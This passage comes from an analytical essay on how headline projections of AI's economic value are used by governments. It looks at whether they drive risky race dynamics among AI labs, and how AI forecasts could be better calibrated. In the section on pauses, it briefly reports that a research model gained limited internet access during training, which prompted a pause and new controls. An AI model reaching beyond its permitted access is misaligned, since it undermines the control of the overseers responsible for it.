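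Hall and Pesenti kept the word "could" and made clear that the estimate wasn't theirs. The next day, PharmaTimes' *AI could bring £630bn to UK by 2035* (2017) reported the £630 billion as something the independent review "concludes". Even the 2.5% baseline growth rate now looks optimistic, because British GDP has grown only about 1% a year since 2017.

The entrepreneur Matt Clifford took a different approach in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), where his opening argument contains no projection. He began by admitting that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years. He argued that if progress slows, Britain will still benefit from using today's systems and from the computers and skills it has paid for. If progress continues and Britain has no stake in advanced AI, other countries will make the important decisions. Clifford called this an "asymmetric bet" because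 investing too little seemed much riskier than investing too much.

In a press release, the UK government (2025) cited an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. In this case, Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* kept both conditions, "if AI is fully embraced" and "if fully realised".

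The £47 billion is easy to misread. It is about 1.5% of British GDP, so it is probably the amount by which annual output would rise each year. If so, the economy would be about £470 billion a year larger after ten years. The headline figure may be unusual in sounding smaller than the claim behind it.

In a later response to its AI Champions, who advise on adoption in particular industries, the UK government switched to the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which it valued at £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. A range is an improvement on "up to", and the low end of this one is less than a third of the IMF figure. But the government remained just as ambitious. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wrote that AI was moving at an "incredibly rapid pace" and that Britain's response had to match it.

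### India and the European Union

India's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also relied on an Accenture estimate, which said AI would raise the country's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, used the estimate to argue for AI in health care, farming, education, cities and transport. It also wanted India to become a "garage" where companies would develop AI for other emerging economies.

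Accenture's scenario projected growth for an economy that had already absorbed AI, which is a large assumption for India. PwC had been more cautious in 2017, expecting much lower adoption in developing countries, so an Indian official making the case for AI had reason to prefer Accenture's scenario.

The European Union's recent plans rely more on spending targets. In the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the European Commission aimed to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. It justified this partly by pointing out that only 13.5% of European companies used AI, a measurement that is much easier to check than a projection.

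In a 2020 explainer for the public, the European Parliament put AI's boost to labour productivity by 2035 at 11% to 37%. The two numbers match Accenture's 2016 results for Spain and Sweden, the lowest and highest of the countries it studied. If they came from there, the range shows how much Accenture's point estimates differed between countries. It does not measure how uncertain any of those estimates was, though readers could mistake it for a margin of uncertainty for Europe as a whole.

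### Targets and security

In July 2017 China's State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to produce more than 1 trillion yuan a year (about $150 billion at the time) and related industries more than 10 trillion yuan. These are targets for the size of industries, so they aren't comparable with PwC's projection that AI would add $7.0 trillion to the whole Chinese economy.

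Targets can also affect the outcome more directly than forecasts do. Local officials and state banks have reason to help meet a target set by the State Council, while PwC has no comparable power to make anyone act on its forecasts. Provinces and cities published their own AI plans soon after the State Council set its AI targets.

PwC's *Sizing the prize* is unlikely to have inspired the Chinese plan, which appeared only weeks later. A more likely influence is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told Paul Mozur (2017) of the New York Times that AlphaGo had deeply affected the country's politicians.

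The White House opened *Winning the Race* (2025), its AI Action Plan, by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Economic benefits are part of the argument, but the plan doesn't rest on an estimate of their dollar value.

### An American number in a Chinese report

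In November 2026, the estimate that AI will contribute $22.3 trillion to the world economy by 2030 was reported as a Chinese finding. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a government-linked institute, published it in its yearly survey of the world's internet at a conference in Wuzhen. *Вклад ИИ в мировую экономику к 2030 году достигнет 22,3 триллиона долларов* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Prime, attributed the number to the academy.

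The figure in the news almost certainly came from the American company IDC, because the total, the percentage and the year all match IDC's cumulative projection. If the 3.7% is right for 2030 alone, the contribution in that year is a little over $5 trillion, less than a quarter of the reported total.

According to CCTV News, the academy warned that AI was widening the gap in digital development between countries. Xinhua's *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026) also used some language of rivalry, summarising the survey as showing major countries putting AI into their national strategies to seize the initiative. A large projection can support either the warning about inequality or the language of rivalry, because large enough gains are worth competing for and it is unfair if poor countries miss out on them.

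### Do the figures change what governments do?

These documents show that governments use headline projections. They are much weaker evidence that the projections change policy.

The British government had already named AI as a major opportunity in January 2017, months before Hall and Pesenti reported. That doesn't rule out Accenture's influence, because its estimate dates from 2016. But the size of the estimate can hardly have mattered. The AI package that the government and industry agreed in 2018 was worth less than £1 billion. Even if AI's true benefit were 1% of Accenture's estimate, it would still be more than six times the cost of the package. The government needed to know how much of the benefit its package would cause, which can't be worked out from an estimate of AI's total value.

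India is a better test, because its government was slow to act on a large projected gain of more than a percentage point of growth a year. It approved its first large national AI programme, worth about $1.25 billion, in March 2024, almost six years after the strategy. The projection evidently wasn't enough to secure that funding sooner.

The United States and China, the main rivals, relied least on these figures. Britain and India can't realistically expect to dominate AI, so expected growth is a large part of their case for spending on it. In such countries, a projection may help a technology minister win an argument with the finance ministry. This is plausible, but a handful of published strategies isn't enough to show it. That would take internal papers or interviews with the officials involved.

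### Talk of a race

Projections could also affect competition between countries by encouraging talk of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, distinguished the dangers of such talk from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it makes careful discussion of AI's risks harder and may persuade rivals that they need to speed up, which can start an actual race. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

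In the UK government's response to Clifford's plan, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, used the language they had warned about. He wrote that "this race is speeding up" and that Britain had to keep moving fast, and he divided the world into countries that would make AI breakthroughs and countries that would have to buy them.

This worry has a good historical precedent. In the 1960 American presidential election, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But the missile gap was a claim that a rival was already ahead, which is more alarming than an estimate of what AI might add to every country's GDP.

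The opposing view is that military and security motives would drive the rivalry regardless of growth projections. American export controls are good evidence for this. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly because of their military uses, although this cost American companies revenue. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when the government extended the limits to a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A government interested only in economic gains would probably have let Nvidia sell the chips. But later that year the US government agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, so security wasn't the only motive.

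The security explanation is more convincing for the United States and China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could still be right, because leaders' talk can make countries more reckless even when they have real reasons to compete. But headline projections are probably a minor source of that talk, since "global dominance" is a more powerful phrase than "14% of GDP".

### First to invent, or best at using it?

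Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that when a technology has uses across the whole economy, countries gain an advantage by spreading it more widely than their rivals do. The usual view is that a country rises by winning a race to dominate a new industry and collecting the profits. Ding argues that spreading a technology takes decades and depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

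In the late 19th century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, particularly synthetic dyes. The United States was behind in much of science, but it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American companies using computers across more of the economy.

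A head start in AI may matter less than how widely a country's companies adopt it. Suppose AI adds 10% to the output of any company that uses it. One country gets it three years early, but the companies that adopt it produce only 20% of the country's output, so it gains 2% of GDP a year. In a rival country that starts later, adopters produce 60% of output, so it gains 6% a year. The rival's total gain catches up a year and a half after it starts, and stays ahead after that.

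If Ding is right, the projections are a weak reason to race to invent AI first. The gains PwC projects and the £47 billion in the British press release come overwhelmingly from using AI, so a country could get most of them with imported systems. The £47 billion figure supports the parts of Clifford's plan about adoption much better than his call for Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Clifford had other reasons for wanting Britain to make AI, such as influence over how it develops, and a country that depends on foreign AI also risks losing access to it.

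Ding's argument relies on only a few historical cases, and it is hard to separate the effects of the United States' skill at spreading technology from those of its huge domestic market and abundant resources. AI may also differ from machine tools. If AI can speed up its own development, a short lead could grow instead of fading, and the leading country might keep its best systems to itself. The case for racing depends far more on whether that happens than on whether AI is worth $7 trillion or $15.7 trillion.

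The Chinese government now seems to be taking AI adoption seriously. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. A Chinese factory that adopts AI doesn't prevent a German one from doing the same, though other governments may treat adoption as another race.

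## Does a larger expected prize lead to faster and riskier deployment?

A company that expects AI to be worth trillions has a reason to hurry, but it also has more to lose if it causes a disaster. Which effect is stronger depends on what the company gets if a rival wins, and on what it would lose in a disaster besides the prize. Economists and political scientists have mathematically modeled race dynamics, in which each party moves faster or takes more risk for fear that a rival will get there first, but there is much less evidence from real companies.

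### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

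A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so skill matters more when µ is high. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε:

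- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. That costs ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and the same lower enmity, the risk is 60%.

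The formula does not include the value of the prize, which Armstrong and colleagues set to 1. Setting it to $15.7 trillion would not change any team's choice, because the winner loses exactly the prize in a disaster. A bigger prize therefore raises the gain from cutting safety and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion.

### A worked example

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 2 and a disaster 0. A careful team has a 50% chance of winning. If it cuts safety, its chance rises to 60%, but one win in ten ends in disaster. It then wins without a disaster 54% of the time, causes a disaster 6% of the time and loses 40% of the time.

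| Winning pays | Losing pays | Expected payoff if careful | Expected payoff if it cuts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | Cut |
| 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.6 | Stay careful |
| 20 | 4 | 12.0 | 12.4 | Cut |
| 20 | 16 | 18.0 | 17.2 | Stay careful |
| 30 | 8 | 19.0 | 19.4 | Cut |

With these probabilities, the team cuts whenever the loser's payoff is less than 40% of the winner's, so doubling every payoff changes neither of the first two choices. In the last row, the winner's payoff is three times as large as in the second row and the loser's is the same, so the team switches to cutting.

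Different headline projections could therefore have opposite effects. PwC projects gains for every region, which raises the expected payoff from losing as well as from winning. A $30 trillion addressable market in a pitch to investors describes what one company might capture, so it is much more likely to widen the gap between the two payoffs.

Researchers disagree about how wide the gap is. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest between the United States and China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a number in a model of two countries, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

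The size of the prize starts to matter when a disaster also causes a loss that does not grow with the prize. Suppose the team would lose a fixed amount D in a disaster, which might represent its existing business or the lives of its staff. Cutting safety raises the expected payoff by 0.2 before counting D and adds a 6% chance of losing D, so the team cuts safety if D is below 3.3. Doubling the prizes raises the gain to 0.4 and the threshold to 6.7. A team with D = 5 would therefore cut safety only after the prizes double.

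That calculation assumes that the rival stays careful. If the rival has already cut, it may cause the disaster, and the team would suffer D even if it had stayed careful. Suppose a team that cuts alone wins 60% of the time, and two teams that both cut each win 50% of the time. With the original prizes, facing a rival that has cut, staying careful is worth 5.08 − 0.06D and cutting is worth 5.4 − 0.1D, so the team now cuts if D is below 8.

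For any D between 3.3 and 8, each team stays careful if it trusts the other and cuts if it doesn't. When D is 0, both cut, and each can expect 5.4 instead of the 6.0 it would get if both stayed careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning to question the common belief that a large enough catastrophe would deter hasty deployment, since the loser would suffer it too.

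### Luck and waiting

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead improves a country's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. If luck matters a lot, a country gains little by cutting safety, and both countries are more careful.

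Luck also changes what happens when rivals know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge could make a race more dangerous, because two teams that discover they are close may both cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if a small lead almost decides who wins. Otherwise it makes the race safer, because many rivals discover they are far apart and compete less.

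Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate the role of uncertainty. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending. The war is an obvious alternative explanation for the increase. But if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, a forecast that powerful AI is two years away could speed up a race more than a forecast that it will be worth twice as much.

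*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which countries can wait until they understand a technology better. A country that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back unless it catches up. The danger comes from a hostile country that is behind but still capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety. If that country catches up, the shared risk falls. In the model, making a technology safer can also backfire, because countries that had been holding back may then deploy a more powerful version.

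Both models keep the value of winning fixed and vary how bad it is to lose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) does consider the size of the reward. It studies a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is in a middle range.

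### When a bigger prize matters

Three economic models from 2026 apply more directly to AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each have a valuable business and compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys everything all three have. The laboratories race harder if the prize alone doubles, because more of their wealth then depends on winning, but not if the value of their businesses doubles too.

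| Prize, as a multiple of one laboratory's other business | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 95% | 81% |

The percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning so that laboratories would spend 50% in the middle case. The model reserves 5% for safety research, so 95% is the most it allows. The direction of the effect is more informative than these figures. On this logic, a start-up with little else to lose should be more tempted by the same trillion-dollar projection than a company with a large existing business.

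In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) look at how quickly profits grow as AI improves. Two firms can race or keep to the pace of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 6% a year if both race and by 3% if both keep to that pace. Racing is then better for the pair only if it carries a disaster risk of less than about 3% a year. If a projection convinces them that profits would grow by 12% a year if both race and by 6% if they don't, they should accept a risk of up to about 6% a year. Doubling profits at every level of capability would not change the risk they should accept, as in the worked example.

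The two firms may race even when both would do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low and pacing is the stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best systems for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

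Having more competitors also leads each firm to spend a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety, according to the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from reaching AGI, an AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they race because "other firms are racing". A firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well try to win.

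A large projection could increase risk indirectly by attracting more entrants, even if it doesn't affect the firms already racing. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### What chief executives say

Most of the survey evidence concerns companies that use AI, not the laboratories that build it. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and 24 industries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that "the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies" before they clearly understood what those technologies were worth to them. Only 37% thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

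The 64% figure, often a natural one to quote in arguments about an AI race, comes from a broadly worded statement. The statement covers "some technologies", not AI in particular, and an executive who had rushed a single purchase could agree with it.

BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) addresses a narrower question, how chief executives feel about investing in AI. BCG asked 640 of them to choose the answer that best reflected their feelings. In Britain, 26% chose "Pressured to act or risk falling behind" and 44% chose "Confident that AI will pay off". The figures were 23% and 52% in the United States, and 3% and 76% in India. Confidence was more common than pressure in every region BCG reported.

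The two surveys are compatible because IBM counted everyone who said that fear had some influence, while BCG counted only those who chose it as the best description. BCG's result is more relevant to headline projections, which seem more likely to make executives confident than afraid of a particular rival. But BCG did not ask where the confidence came from, so it could reflect a consultancy's forecast or a successful pilot project.

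Both firms sell help with AI, and IBM added to the pressure it was measuring. In the foreword to IBM's study, vice chairman Gary Cohn wrote that leaders who weren't using AI and their own data were "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

Later surveys are mixed. A Cisco survey of 2,500 chief executives found record confidence in AI but growing anxiety about moving too slowly (Carey, 2026, *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They're Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*). The software company Dataiku concluded from its own surveys that chief executives feared falling behind in 2025 but were more afraid of being held accountable for AI in 2026 (The National, 2026). If Dataiku is right, the expected cost of failure has risen, which in the worked example is a reason to slow down.

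Companies can also adopt AI quickly without their leaders deciding to. CIO Dive reports that 70% of the technology executives in another IBM survey said teams were deploying AI faster than their IT departments could track. This untracked use is risky, but employees who install AI tools to save time are probably not thinking about rivals or world GDP in 2030.

### Rushed releases and resignations

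The evidence on the laboratories themselves consists mostly of individual cases. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Google's promotional material included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week. Some employees said they had felt pressure to meet a May launch date, which fell the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In both cases the company was facing a rival's announcement, and neither case shows that a projection of AI's total value played any part.

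*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 also complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

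People who give up well-paid jobs to give a warning probably mean it, and they have seen decisions that outsiders haven't. But those who leave in protest are the ones who disagree most, and a general charge of irresponsibility doesn't show whether rivals, revenue, investors or overconfidence caused the behaviour.

### Pauses

OpenAI also paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and new controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

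These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, but weaker evidence that a laboratory would accept a long delay, because a short one barely hurts its competitive position. In Gan's model, arriving eleven days later lowers a laboratory's odds against a given rival by less than 3%, while arriving a year later cuts them by about 60%. The pauses also affected training and testing, so they are little help in predicting whether OpenAI would hold back a finished product while a competitor released one.

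In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Another explanation for such calls, based on the models, is that a company may want a rule that binds everyone because it expects to lose if it slows down alone.

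A rule for everyone would also reduce risk much more than one laboratory slowing down alone. When one of Gan's three laboratories cuts research to the level that would be best for all of them together, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Together, these cuts achieve 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

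Commercial penalties could restrain companies without any agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Successful suits of this kind would raise D in the worked example. But it is unclear whether the market's reaction to Bard gave companies a reason for caution. Investors may have been punishing Google for a careless launch, or they may have decided that it was falling behind Microsoft, which would be a reason to hurry even more.

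### Rivals or projections?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of headline projections on risky deployment from the effects of visible rivals, revenue and gains in capability. All of these have grown together since ChatGPT's release, so their effects are hard to separate by looking at what companies did. Experiments could separate them, but so far most have tested the effect of rivals.

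In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe moves. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe move also raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

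Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe move were roughly 80% to 90% higher if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The prize was the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one makes people more reckless. Players also bore the risk of their own unsafe moves, whereas the race models are mostly about disasters that everyone shares.

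Real firms provide similar evidence. *Innovation Across Borders*, a trial by economists at the European Central Bank and elsewhere, was designed for about 5,000 firms in 12 EU countries in late 2025. It gave randomly chosen firms accurate figures on how many of their competitors were investing in AI. Most firms had guessed too low. When the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest rose by one percentage point, the firm's own expected investment rate rose by about 0.57 points. Information about foreign competitors had no significant effect. A similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms found that information about competitors increased plans to use robots but had no significant effect on plans to use AI.

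The closest test of a projection's effect is a survey experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, which studied how information about AI's promised productivity gains affects their plans for adoption and staffing. This design can separate the effect of the promised gains from the effect of rivals' behaviour. But planning to use an AI tool is very different from deciding to release a frontier model before its safety tests are finished. Only a handful of laboratories make such release decisions, so a randomised trial would be almost impossible. Internal records of why they chose particular launch dates would be more useful.

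## What would better-calibrated economic forecasting of AI require?

PwC could have made its $15.7 trillion projection much easier to check without changing its model. It named a quantity (world GDP at 2016 prices) and a year (2030), but didn't say how likely AI was to add that much, how the baseline would change after a pandemic or a war, or who outside PwC would grade the result. Macroeconomists who forecast next year's growth already supply some of this information, and a team of researchers supplied most of it for AI in 2025 and 2026.

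### A quantity, a date and a baseline

A forecast that others can check has to be about a number that somebody will publish, such as American output per hour in 2030 as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reports it. Specifying the first report matters because later revisions can be as large as the effect economists expect from AI. A forecast of AI's own contribution to output can't be checked this way, since nobody observes the economy without AI.

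Conditional forecasts get around part of this problem. A forecaster predicts growth if AI advances quickly and, separately, growth if it advances slowly. After 2030, observers decide which condition came true and grade only that forecast. The gap between the two forecasts is an imperfect estimate of how much growth faster AI adds, because a strong economy might fund faster AI progress as well as benefit from it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the difficulty with an election. People may vote out a party because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy the following year doesn't show that the winners caused it.

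A publisher that still wants to report AI's contribution should publish its baseline as a separate forecast and say in advance which shocks will change it. Otherwise it can explain away any disappointing GDP figure by lowering the baseline afterwards.

### Why a range needs a probability

Macroeconomists routinely attach probabilities to their ranges. In a regular survey for the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School, they give a central forecast of American growth along with a 10th and a 90th percentile (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). Each forecaster sees an 80% chance that growth will fall between those two percentiles.

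A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. For ranges, a standard choice is the interval score:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome falling outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better. The score penalizes vague forecasts through the width and wrong ones through the second term.

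For example, McKinsey estimated in 2015 that connected devices would be worth $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion in 2020, a range with a width of 2.5 in trillions of dollars. If the true value was $1.6 trillion, the top of McKinsey's later estimate, the range contained it and the score is the width, 2.5. If the true value was $0.74 trillion, the bottom of that later estimate, the range missed it by 0.36, which adds a penalty of 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 and brings the score to 6.1.

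Those scores treat McKinsey's range as an 80% interval, but McKinsey never gave it a probability. Other readings give quite different grades:

| Probability attached to the range | Score if the outcome was $1.6 trillion | Score if it was $0.74 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 16.9 |

A miss counts much more against a forecaster who was 95% sure than against one who was 50% sure. McKinsey's forecast can't be properly graded, because nobody knows how sure McKinsey was and the outcome is disputed.

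The 2/α in the formula gives forecasters a reason to report the range they believe. Suppose a forecaster lowers the bottom of an 80% range by 0.1. The extra width always worsens the score by 0.1, but when the outcome falls below the range, the penalty for missing shrinks by 10 × 0.1 = 1. Lowering the bottom improves the expected score only if the chance of the outcome falling below it is more than 10%. Forecasters can therefore expect the best score by placing the bottom where they think that chance is 10%, and the same reasoning applies to the top.

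An interval score means little without another forecaster's score on the same question to compare it with. A forecaster who had given a range of $0.5 trillion to $2 trillion would have scored 1.5 at either outcome, while a more cautious one who had given $0 to $10 trillion would have scored 10.

### Capability, adoption and effect

A forecaster who publishes only a total for AI's economic value can be right by accident, because errors about what AI can do, how much people use it and what they gain from it can cancel out. For example, an analyst might expect AI to be capable of 50% of tasks, firms to use it for 20% of those, and each use to save 25% of the cost, for a total saving of 2.5%. If AI turns out to be capable of 80% of tasks but firms use it for only 12.5% of those, the total is still 2.5%. The analyst was wrong about both capability and adoption, which will probably make the next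 forecast less accurate.

Forecasting adoption separately from the benefit of each use also helps show where an error came from. McKinsey could attribute most of its error on connected devices to slow adoption because it had estimated the two separately.

### Adjusting for past errors

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to judge a new one. A forecaster divides each past outcome by its forecast, then multiplies the new forecast by the typical ratio. The spread of the ratios suggests how wide the new forecast's range should be. Britain's Treasury has long told government departments to do something similar for public projects, by raising estimated costs to offset the optimism seen in past estimates.

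The adjustment works well for railways because planners have built many of them. For AI, the result depends almost entirely on which cases the forecaster picks. McKinsey cut its top estimate for connected devices in 2020 to 44% of the original, and the same cut would reduce PwC's $15.7 trillion to about $7 trillion. By contrast, solar capacity ended up at more than ten times the forecast, and multiplying PwC's figure by ten gives $157 trillion, more than PwC's own projection for the whole world economy in 2030.

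Past technologies that changed the whole economy are probably a better reference class than either. The computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added about 0.65 percentage points to annual US growth in total factor productivity, according to figures that Karger and colleagues cite. They calculate that the economists they surveyed expect AI to add roughly half that much by 2030 and about the full amount by 2050. This comparison doesn't settle who is right, but anyone who forecasts an acceleration three times as large as the computer boom's should have to explain why.

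### Updates, archives and outside graders

McKinsey and Gartner both cut an estimate for one year while announcing a larger figure for a later one. Publishers could make such cuts clear by printing each new estimate beside the old one for the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group that studies prediction, has begun to repeat its questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's first updates to its answers to a question the institute had asked in the summer of 2025.

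Someone also has to keep the original wording of a forecast, because a publisher can edit or delete a web page. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is a small example, linking each item of AI news to an archived copy of its source.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus solve several of these problems. They write questions with a deadline and a rule for settling them, record and date every forecast, and grade the results themselves. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about one million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. Alexander complains that the platforms cover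 few questions and that people exploit the exact wording of the rules for settling them.

### A forecast of AI and the US economy

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the closest so far to a properly calibrated forecast of AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of those surveyed had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Answering the questions took eight hours on average.

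Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work and compresses years of research into months or days.

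AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Respondents then forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario, and gave percentiles for the overall forecast and the rapid-progress scenario. The table combines the two groups of AI experts and shows each group's average probability and median growth forecasts. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

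| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | US growth a year, 2025–29 | The same if progress is rapid | Growth a year in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
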